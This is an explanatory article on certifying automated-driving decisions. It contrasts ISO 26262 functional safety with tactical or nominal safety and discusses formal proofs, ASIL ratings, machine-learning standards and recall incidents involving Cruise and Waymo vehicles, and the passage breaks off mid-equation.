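# Certifying tactical driving decisions: how they differ from functional safety, and whether learned planning can be proven safe

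## How an automated car decides, and what certifying it means

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a car, under conditions set by its maker. A car with an ADS can hurt people because a part fails, such as a radar, a brake line or a program. It can also hurt people when every part works as intended but the system makes a bad decision, such as pulling out in front of a lorry. Engineers call protection against failures functional safety, and the car industry has had a standard for it, ISO 26262, since 2011. Tactical safety, which many engineers call nominal safety, is the safety of the manoeuvres themselves when nothing has failed. The methods for it are newer and much weaker. The software that chooses the manoeuvres is increasingly a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions of numbers to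 fit examples rather than from written rules.

Whether anyone can prove such a network's decisions safe depends partly on what the words mean, and several of them have exact meanings.

### The driving task

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International and usually called J3016. J3016 divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon.

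On a drive to a hospital appointment, leaving at nine and taking the ring road are strategic choices. Picking a gap in oncoming traffic for a left turn is a tactical choice, and the small steering and accelerator corrections that keep the car on its line during the turn are operational. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) puts the tactical level at a few seconds and the operational level at milliseconds. *A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes the levels in software as nested control loops. Strategic components send commands to tactical components, which command operational ones, and only the operational components move the steering and the brakes. The boundaries between levels are not sharp. J3016 counts a split-second swerve around a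 sudden obstacle as operational, though the swerve also seems to be a choice of manoeuvre.

The tactical and operational levels together make up what J3016 calls the dynamic driving task. An ADS performs all of it within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions its makers designed it for. One ODD might be motorways with low-speed traffic in fair weather. When the car leaves its ODD, or something it needs for driving breaks, someone or something has to perform the fallback, which means either taking over the driving or bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop. The upper levels of automation differ mainly in who or what performs the fallback.

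| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes for a moment at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest, and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in |
| 3 | Drives within its ODD | Takes over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Drives within its ODD and performs its own fallback | Rides as a passenger |
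| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical driver could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Only systems at levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). The level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it does it, so "level 4" on a data sheet is not evidence of safety.

Fallback involves tactical decisions as well as functional safety. A breakdown often triggers it, but heavy snow can also push a car out of its ODD while every component is working. The car must then decide whether to stop in its lane or cross to the shoulder, and that decision may be hard.

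### One left turn, step by step

The car on its way to the hospital is now waiting in a junction to turn left, in a country that drives on the right. Traffic is coming the other way, and a pedestrian is standing near the crossing on the side street.

An automated car first takes readings of its surroundings many times a second, using cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects). The robotaxi company Waymo uses all three. According to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the geometry, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in rain and fog. Perception then turns the readings into a description of the scene: an oncoming car 97 metres away at 50 km/h, a pedestrian standing still. Prediction estimates what could happen next. The oncoming car will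 probably hold its speed, but it might slow down to turn, and the pedestrian might step out.

Next comes planning, which Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, split into route, behaviour and trajectory planning. The route already calls for a left turn. Behaviour planning picks between going and yielding. Suppose the car needs five seconds to clear the oncoming lane and its engineers want two seconds to spare. At 50 km/h the other car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the gap is just big enough, and the car goes. Trajectory planning works out where the car should be at each instant. Hu and colleagues write that as an optimisation problem, which in outline is

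$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_{k} C(s_k,a_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k)\ \text{ and }\ s_k\in\Omega_{\text{free}}\ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $s_k$ is the car's state at step $k$ (position, speed and so on), $a_k$ is the steering and acceleration the planner chooses for that step, $C$ is a penalty that might count delay and discomfort, $f$ is the physics of the car, and $\Omega_{\text{free}}$ is the set of collision-free states. Control then converts the trajectory into movements of the steering, motor and brakes, and the cycle starts again with new readings.

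Collision avoidance enters that formula only through $\Omega_{\text{free}}$, which perception and prediction supply. If the oncoming car is actually doing 70 km/h, it covers the same 97 metres in five seconds and arrives just as the turning car clears the lane, leaving no margin even though the optimiser solved its problem correctly.

A second difficulty is that the car's own movements change the scene. If it creeps forward, the oncoming driver may brake, or may speed up to close the gap. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* that a planner leaves out this effect if it first predicts what everyone else will do and then plans around the prediction.

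### Three ways to build the planner

The planner is the part of the ADS that makes the tactical decisions and turns them into a path. Engineers can write one by hand. For the junction, it might be a state machine with the states "approach", "wait" and "go", plus a rule that lets the car move from "wait" to "go" only when the gap exceeds seven seconds. Planners of this kind did well in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars through mock city streets, run by the US military's research agency. An engineer can read such a program line by line. But as Hoel and colleagues note, its rules do not carry over to situations nobody foresaw, and city traffic produces many such situations.

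A learned planner with separate perception still works from a description of the scene, but a neural network replaces the rules. Some of these networks learn by imitation, from recordings of human driving, and others by reinforcement, which is trial and error (usually in a simulator) with a numerical reward. Hoel and colleagues trained a network that took in the state of the traffic and produced a probability for each available manoeuvre and an estimate of how well the drive would go from that state. A search program used both to look several moves ahead, and a hand-made restriction ruled out actions that led to a collision. The system drove only on simulated highways. Hu and colleagues report, in a survey of the literature up to August 2025, that on real roads developers often use learning only to choose the manoeuvre and leave the path to conventional software, which also acts as a safeguard.

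An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a path, or directly into steering commands. In its pure form, it has no intermediate list of objects for an engineer to inspect. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that build their systems this way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that Tesla once used separate modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

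These systems are now reaching customers, though mostly in small numbers or with a human on board. In September 2026, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road in Austin for paying riders, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that Wayve and Uber started rides there the same month, with drivers still in the cars. Mercedes-Benz has signed a deal to build Wayve's software into production cars within two years, according to Lambert (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*.

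Waymo, with more than 200 million driverless miles, is harder to classify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that is trained end to end but also produces explicit objects and road-map elements along the way, which engineers and other software can check. A separate onboard layer then checks every path the model proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, though that doesn't make it wrong. In its 2026 account, Waymo calls the checking layer itself "AI-based". This matters for proof because the layer is probably not a short, hand-written program that would be simple enough to verify.

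These labels are a little misleading. "End-to-end" strictly means a way of training in which the error signal flows back through the whole network, and engineers can train a network of distinct modules this way. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly undivided network, but no public account of what it does. Nvidia, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, runs a classical planner and a learned one side by side, and an arbitration layer chooses between their paths, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry conference. For proving something about a system, the useful fact is whether it produces a readable description of the scene anywhere between the sensors and the decision.

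### Risk and certificates

No car on a public road is free of risk, with or without a human driver. In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car turning across the path of another, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A left turn with ten seconds to spare carries less risk than one with two, but a car that insists on ten seconds may wait at the junction for a very long time. The industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context. The first worldwide rules for driverless cars, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require makers to show that their cars are free of unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Showing this depends partly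 on a judgement about what people will tolerate. Mathematics might prove that a car always leaves two seconds to spare, but people would still have to judge whether two seconds is enough.

Certification applies to a type of vehicle or the system inside it, not to a single decision such as a left turn. In Europe and Japan, it means type approval, in which a public authority examines the type before the maker may sell it. In the United States, it means self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicles meet the rules, and the authority tests them afterwards and has them recalled if they do not.

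A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Type approval and self-certification determine who certifies the vehicle, while the safety case provides the justification and can support either. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the UN rules consist of two texts, one that countries can apply through self-certification or national type approval, and one that provides for type approval that member countries recognise from one another. Both rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A mathematical proof, if a maker has one, would be one piece of evidence in the safety case, alongside simulations, track tests and road miles.

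### What a proof consists of

A formal proof about a car has a model, a property and assumptions. Selvaraj and colleagues offer a compact specimen. Their car must stop at or before some point ahead, perhaps a red light or the back of a queue, and the claim they prove has the form

$$\text{init}\ \rightarrow\ [\mathcal{M}]\ \text{guarantee}$$

The model $\mathcal{M}$ is a small mathematical program for the controller and the moving car. In it, position changes at the rate of the speed, speed changes at the rate of the acceleration, and the controller acts at least once every $T$ seconds. "Init" is the set of starting conditions. "Guarantee" is the property that at or beyond a critical position $x_c$ the car never exceeds a critical speed $v_c$, which is zero for a full stop. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of", so the formula covers infinitely many runs, while testing samples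 only some of them.

The heart of such an argument is school physics. A car at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $b$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so at position $x$ it can still stop in time as long as

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}\ \le\ x_c-x$$

The controller accepts a requested acceleration only if the inequality will still hold $T$ seconds later, and otherwise brakes fully. If the inequality holds at the start, it holds after the first step, and therefore after the second and every later step. Such a condition is called an invariant. Selvaraj and colleagues let the requested acceleration take any value between two limits, so their result covers both a hand-written planner and a neural network, provided the safety controller can override the planner.

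A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops from 100 km/h in 48 metres. On a wet road, the same car may manage only 4 m/s². If it starts braking at the last moment the rule permits, it reaches the stop line at about 71 km/h. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the value of $b$ was an assumption about tyres and asphalt that was false on that road.

Other assumptions can fail in the same way. The critical position $x_c$ comes from a different component, and if that component misses the queue ahead, the controller will work as designed but stop the car in the wrong place. The code on the car's computer may also differ from the model. In the logic that Selvaraj and colleagues use, a test in the model, such as whether the requested acceleration is within its limits, acts as an assumption. Any run that fails the test is excluded from the set of possible runs, so the theorem does not cover it.

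The guaranteed property can also be the wrong one. A car satisfies the guarantee in full even if it brakes so hard that the van behind runs into it, or if it never moves at all.

Selvaraj and colleagues reasonably count the search for assumptions among the method's benefits. When a proof attempt fails because $b$ has no limit, the engineers learn that the ODD needs a condition on road grip. Someone still has to check whether the road outside the hospital meets that condition.

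## Functional safety: protection against faults

ISO 26262 deals with harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its committee adapted it from IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers random hardware failures, such as a transistor that burns out, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake built into every car of a model. It leaves out "nominal performance", which is how well a system does its job when nothing has failed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the first edition, gave adaptive cruise control as an example of a system whose nominal performance was outside its scope.

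The following example applies the method to one fault. A car with a human driver is travelling at 130 km/h on a busy motorway when its brakes come on fully without a command to brake. The steps are those of the standard, but the ratings and time limits are illustrative.

### From a hazard to an ASIL

Engineers start by writing down what the system is, what it does and what they assume about its surroundings. Here the system is an electronic brake controller with sensors, valves and a pump that can build brake pressure without the driver pressing the pedal. Stability control needs this pump, but the pump also makes it possible for an electronic fault to brake the car.

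The engineers then carry out a hazard analysis. They list the ways each function could go wrong, such as being absent, too strong, too weak, late or unrequested. Unrequested braking, for example, creates the hazard of unintended deceleration. They then pair each hazard with different driving situations and rate each pair separately, because the harm a fault causes depends heavily on where it happens. Unwanted full braking might do little harm in a car park, but on a motorway a lorry 30 metres behind could hit the car.

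Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in that situation, not how often the part fails. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures whether the driver or other people nearby could still avoid the harm. For the motorway, a team would probably choose S3, since the lorry could hit the car at high speed, and E4, since many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on such roads. It would choose C3 if it expected fewer than nine in ten drivers to avoid the crash, which seems right here because the driver cannot release brakes that the electronics are holding on.

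A lookup table turns the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strictly the engineers must work from then on. For severity S3 it reads:

| | C3 | C2 | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | D | C | B |
| E3 | C | B | A |
| E2 | B | A | QM |
| E1 | A | QM | QM |

D is the strictest level. QM stands for quality management and means that normal development practice is enough. The whole table reduces to adding the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A zero in any rating means no ASIL.

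Adding works because the classes are roughly logarithmic. E4 means more than 10% of driving time, E3 between 1% and 10%, and E2 less than 1%. Controllability follows a similar scale for the share of drivers who would fail to avoid the harm. In outline,

$$f_{\text{harm}}\ \approx\ f_{\text{fault}}\times P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{harm not avoided})$$

so moving down one class of exposure or controllability cuts the frequency of harm about tenfold, and society can tolerate the fault about ten times as often. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, explain the ASIL in the same way, as the risk reduction still needed once exposure and controllability have lowered the frequency of accidents. One consequence is that a fault that could kill someone may get no ASIL at all. S3, E2 and C1 add up to only six.

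The motorway case adds up to ten, so it gets ASIL D. The hazard takes the highest level found in any situation, and the team writes a safety goal to prevent the hazard. The goal might read: "The brake system shall not slow the car by more than 2 m/s² beyond what the driver or another system requested, for longer than 200 milliseconds." The time limit matters because a car braking at 8 m/s² loses about 6 km/h in 200 milliseconds, which the lorry driver may barely notice, but 58 km/h in two seconds.

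### From the goal to the parts

A safety goal applies to the whole car, so the team has to turn it into requirements on components. They first pick a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without unreasonable risk. For this fault, the system could switch off all electronic braking functions, leave the driver with the ordinary hydraulic pedal and light a red warning lamp. In a car with no driver, a second braking system would have to take over because nobody could press the pedal. The system must detect the fault and reach the safe state within the 200 milliseconds.

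Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its safety goal. The standard also allows ASIL decomposition, in which two independent components share an ASIL D requirement and each meets it at ASIL B. Developing two components to ASIL B often costs less than developing one to ASIL D. For example, the main controller might calculate the brake pressure while a separate monitor compares that pressure with the request and cuts power to the pump if the two differ.

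Most mechanisms that catch faults are simple. Messages on the car's internal network carry a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that the message was corrupted. A counter in each message reveals missing or repeated ones. Plausibility checks compare sources that should agree. If the pressure sensor shows hard braking but neither the pedal nor any other system has requested it, something has failed.

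Lockstep cores and watchdog timers protect processors against faults. In lockstep, two cores run the same program on the same inputs, and a small circuit compares their outputs at every step. If a stray particle flips a bit in one core, the outputs differ and the circuit shuts off both outputs. Lockstep can't detect a programming mistake, because both cores execute the same mistake and their outputs still match. A watchdog is a separate timer that the program has to reset every few milliseconds. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and forces the controller into its safe state.

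Engineers test the safety mechanisms by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. While a test rig simulates motorway driving, they might short a sensor wire, cut the power for a moment, flip bits in memory or put a false braking request on the network. They then check whether the system reaches its safe state within the clear pass mark of 200 milliseconds. They take the list of faults to inject from the hazard analysis.

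### Targets for hardware

Random failures have rates, which engineers estimate from reliability handbooks, suppliers' tests and returned parts. Part 5 of the standard sets targets for them:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Violations of the safety goal per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

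Suppose that the parts of the brake controller together fail 1,000 times per billion hours. Many of those failures are harmless or trigger a safety mechanism, and the rest lead straight to unwanted braking. The single-point fault metric is the share that does not:

$$\text{SPFM}=1-\frac{\lambda_{\text{direct}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a failure rate. At 99%, at most 10 of the 1,000 failures may get through. The latent-fault metric concerns faults that do nothing at first but leave a protection out of action, such as a dead watchdog that nobody notices. Of the remaining 990 failures, at most 99 may stay hidden in this way.

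The hourly target is absolute. Ten failures per billion hours is exactly 10⁻⁸ per hour, so a controller with this many failing parts would have to exceed 99% or use more reliable components. Makers may also derive the hourly target from field data on similar, well-trusted designs.

A limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour is strict but still allows some failures. Ten million cars that each drive 300 hours a year could meet it with up to 30 such failures a year in total.

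Duplication makes such low rates practical, as long as the copies fail independently. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail within the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as a shared power supply or water in a common connector, the rate of double failures rises to about 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a thousand times higher, and ten times the ASIL D limit. The analysis must therefore include a search for shared causes, which in many designs probably matters more than the quality of either channel.

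### What makes this certifiable

An assessor can check the work because a fault is a deviation from a documented design. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the standard's chain of definitions, in which malfunctioning behaviour means failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". If the design intent is that the electronics brake only on request, unrequested braking is a fault, and the assessor does not have to judge whether braking was wise at that moment.

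The ways a part can fail can also be listed. A wheel-speed sensor can go silent, stick at one value, drift or give readings outside its range, and engineers have decades of experience with such failures. The driving situations are manageable too, at least for conventional systems. Warg and colleagues attribute this to how little a driver expects from such a function. The brakes only have to work when the driver decides to use them. The standard requires a written argument that the safety goals are complete, and a reviewer with the highest degree of independence it defines must examine that argument.

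Engineers can also assess parts one at a time. Serban and colleagues describe how carmakers have suppliers develop and certify components, then integrate them. A supplier can show that its brake controller meets an ASIL D requirement without knowing which roads the car will use. The carmaker checks that the supplier's assumptions hold in its car, for example that the power supply is separate.

Koopman and Widen point out that functional safety assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. That is nearly true of a brake operated by a human driver. They also note that the standard does not explicitly require a manufacturer to add up the risks from separate hazards, so a car passes if each hazard is acceptable on its own. They warn that the controllability rating is hard to apply to a car without a human driver.

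### Software has no failure rate

The arithmetic above applies only to hardware, since software doesn't wear out. If the brake program mishandles one rare combination of wheel speeds, it will do so every time that combination occurs, in every car that runs the same version. The failure rate depends on how often the combination occurs, which nobody can look up for a mistake that hasn't been found. So ISO 26262 sets a development process for software rather than a failure-rate target, even at ASIL D.

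The process follows the V-model. Engineers work down the left side of the V, writing requirements for the whole system, then for its architecture, then for single units of code. They then work up the right side, testing each level against the specification from the same level on the left. The standard has tables of methods for each step, and each method's grade depends on the ASIL. The grades are "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation either way. A developer who uses a method outside the tables has to give a rationale.

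One "++" method for ASIL D code is a demanding form of test coverage. If the program brakes when "pedal pressed AND speed above zero", the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Formal verification, the kind of mathematical proof Selvaraj and colleagues carried out for their stopping controller, is rated only "+" at ASIL C and D and "o" at the lower levels, so a maker can reach the strictest level without mathematically proving anything about its code.

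For software, then, meeting ASIL D shows that people worked carefully. Careful work should produce fewer mistakes, but there is no accepted way to calculate a probability of harm from it. *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles* (Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues, 2017) mentions doubts about whether anyone can explain scientifically how the ratings affect safety.

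The ratings also depend on judgement. Khastgir and colleagues report that experts disagree about the same hazardous event, and that the same expert may rate it differently on another day. In the motorway example, a team that expected most drivers to cope would choose C2, and the hazard would drop from ASIL D to ASIL C. The hourly hardware target would then be ten times looser for the same car. Khastgir and colleagues prefer fixed rules based on measurable quantities. In their sample rules for hitting a pedestrian, severity is S0 when the car is moving at less than 11 km/h and the pedestrian at less than 2 km/h, and it reaches S3 when the car exceeds 16 km/h and the pedestrian is moving at around 5 km/h. Such rules would make the ratings consistent, but whether the ratings are correct depends on injury data.

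### Where machine learning fits badly

Trained networks are software, so they fall under the part of the standard that relies on process. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki found five places where machine learning did not fit the standard.

Learned functions complicate hazard analysis because they can create hazards without malfunctioning, for example when drivers come to trust them too much. A network can also fail because of poor training data or an unsuitable structure, neither of which appears on an ordinary list of software faults. Training examples replace a written specification, but they never cover every case. An end-to-end network also has no separate parts to which engineers could assign separate requirements.

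The fifth misfit was that many of the recommended methods assume a person wrote the code. The paper counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for single units of code, and found that about 40% of those 34 did not apply to machine learning. Other techniques, such as test coverage, can still be carried out but may reveal little. A simple network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test image may run every line of the program. The coverage report will then show 100%, even though the engineers have learned almost nothing about how the network treats other images.

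Some of these problems are easy to fix. The program that executes a network is ordinary code, so its developers can follow the usual rules. The missing specification is a harder problem, because the tests on the right side of the V check the system against what engineers wrote on the left. Nobody has written down what counts as a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and there would be much less need for a trained network if someone could.

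Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end learning. That advice made sense if the goal was to fit the standard as it stood in 2017, but several companies have since adopted the approach. In a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki adapted each requirement in the software part of the standard to supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and proposed new requirements where they found gaps. They wrote that the understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy".

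In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers both malfunctions of AI components and inadequate performance without a malfunction, so it extends both ISO 26262 and its companion ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the training and test data through a separate life cycle, add architectural measures such as monitors, and keep monitoring the component after release. They use the evidence to argue that the component is safe enough for its role.

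ISO/PAS 8800 gives training data and the particular failure modes of networks a place in the process, which they lacked in 2017. But it has no counterpart to the 10⁻⁸ per hour target for hardware, so developers have to set and defend their own targets for a network. It also doesn't supply the missing specification. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) still says that ISO 26262 needs adapting to accommodate machine learning. The paper finds that all the current standards depend on listing cases, and that the end-to-end networks that perform best are the least suited to that approach.

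### The next edition

A third edition of ISO 26262 is being developed. Work on the new Part 3 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post by the testing and certification company UL, predicted publication in 2027, with a software part tailored to machine learning and aligned with ISO/PAS 8800.

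That date still looks possible. According to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a twelve-week ballot opened on 14 October 2026 on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as the qualification of software components. The draft of the hardware part went to ballot the same day. Voting runs until early January 2027, and the texts can still change afterwards.

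Better rules for machine learning would help engineers show that a learned component does what its developers intended. The standard would still not cover driving decisions, because the draft of Part 8 keeps the 2018 exclusion of nominal performance word for word.

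## Tactical safety: harm from decisions when nothing has failed

Engineering standards did not cover driving decisions because human drivers made them, and governments licensed the drivers. In the conference talk *Tactical Safety Reasoning*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) described this as a division of labour in which carmakers handle functional safety and drivers handle the rest. Once an ADS replaces the driver, nobody is responsible for the driver's share, and the speakers argued that this share needs its own definition and new standards.

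### Three overlapping terms

They defined tactical safety as "safe planning and execution of driving manoeuvres", together with the response to traffic events and the fallback. They meant it to complement functional safety. The definition follows J3016's division of the driving task, so it depends on what the car is doing (choosing a gap, reacting to a cyclist, pulling over after a breakdown), not on why it goes wrong.

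Nominal safety is whether a car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software run without errors. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, used the term in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They pointed out that a car with perfect functional safety can still crash because of "bad logic in the code", and that no standard for nominal safety existed at the time.

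ISO 21448 (2022), the SOTIF standard, covers hazards caused by two kinds of insufficiency. Either the specification of a function omits a situation or handles it badly, or a component doesn't perform well enough to meet the specification, such as a camera that misses a dark coat at dusk. Developers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. It has no counterpart to the ASIL, so manufacturers choose and defend their own acceptance criteria.

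The three terms agree on the central cases and differ at the edges:

| Event | Tactical safety | Nominal safety | SOTIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car in perfect order turns left across an oncoming lorry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A working camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| A radar dies, and the car stops in the fast lane although the shoulder is free | Yes | No | Doubtful |
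| A driver falls asleep while using a driver-assistance system | No | No | Yes |

The camera case gets a "partly" because both papers focus on decisions but also discuss the sensing that decisions depend on. The radar case shows the main difference between tactical and nominal safety. A fault started the event, so the car was no longer running without errors, but stopping in the fast lane was still a bad choice of manoeuvre.

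The boundary with functional safety is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assign software bugs to functional safety and bad logic to nominal safety, but both can produce identical behavior. Suppose a planner accepts five-second gaps at a junction where it needs seven. This is a bug if an engineer meant to type 7 and typed 5, but bad logic if the engineer chose 5 deliberately.

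### Three incidents

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

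The pull-over was a safety feature. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition and had not detected the woman underneath it. Cruise told the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that its software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved in a collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The company recalled the software, which had run on 950 vehicles.

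The system missed the woman, which was a perception error. But it also made a poor decision, because after hitting a person it moved off without establishing where that person was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that waiting for remote staff to confirm that moving was safe would have avoided the dragging. This policy would have worked even with the perception error. The decision was tactical under Serban and colleagues' definition, which includes fallback. *Minimal risk manoeuvre* (2020), an entry in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, likewise describes such manoeuvres as tactical or operational.

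Whether there was also a fault depends on Cruise's internal documents. ISO 26262 defines a malfunction relative to the design intent, and Cruise described the pull-over as "not the desired post-collision response". If the design required the car to stay put after hitting a pedestrian, an assessor could call the pull-over a malfunction. If the design didn't cover a pedestrian under the car, the same event was an insufficiency of the specification.

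Perception played a much smaller part when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in 2025. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the system sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and moved it.

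Waymo reported that the sensors worked throughout, and nobody was hit. The mistake began in prediction, but it became dangerous because the planner ranked keeping out of the way above staying stopped. The feature for priority vehicles had been in the cars before August without causing this behaviour. An assessor who had approved the planner on its own would therefore have had to reassess it after a different component changed. Parts of a conventional car also depend on each other, but a supplier can usually document those dependencies.

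The clearest decision error of the three happened on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. Nothing had failed, but the system had not determined the water's depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain hazards, such as a ball near the kerb, but it does little to protect a car that enters water deep enough to float it.

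### Correct driving has no complete description

A brake controller can be certified partly because its design is documented, its exposure to dangerous situations is known, and a driver can step in. For driving decisions, each of these conditions is weaker or absent.

In the motorway example, unrequested braking was a measurable departure from what the engineers had written. The maker of an automated car promises something much vaguer, which Warg and colleagues summarise as "drive safely from point A to B". This promise extends to other road users as well as passengers, and it covers a practically endless range of situations unless the ODD is very narrow. A learned planner has no written description of its behaviour.

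Traffic law is too vague to use directly as a specification. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, note that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in Britain's Highway Code would leave it just as ambiguous. Drivers must take "reasonable care", and ideas about what is reasonable can change. A German rule forbids changing lanes to overtake if this would endanger anyone behind, so the researchers who translated it into formal logic first had to decide what "endanger" means. Human learners face the same vague rules, but a driving examiner sits next to them and interprets the rules.

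A safety specification may not need a complete description of the situations a car will meet. The specification of a brake doesn't list every road, and a rule such as "always be able to stop within the distance you can see to be clear" applies even in situations that no one has imagined. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took this approach with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a small set of driving rules in mathematical form. A planner that provably obeyed such a rule would be safer in a way that an assessor could check.

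Short rules don't fully solve the problem. They leave numbers open, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and Mobileye's researchers wanted regulators to help choose them. Rules also conflict. Waymo's cars went wrong in ranking two sensible ones, keeping out of a bus's way and waiting for children to cross. Thirty rules form 435 pairs, and engineers would have to decide which rule takes priority in every pair that can conflict. Warg and colleagues are also sceptical of substitute rules such as "never exceed the speed limit", because it would be hard to show that a set of them was complete or that obeying them made driving safe.

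### The planner changes its own exposure

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate exposure from statistics on how people use their cars. Unlike a brake controller, a planner affects those statistics, because its earlier decisions determine which situations the car encounters.

Imagine a street with parked vans. A pedestrian steps out from behind one of them, 12 metres ahead of an automated car. The system takes half a second to react, and the car then brakes at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is

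$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking rate. If that exceeds the available distance $D$, and the car has begun to brake before it gets there, it hits the pedestrian at

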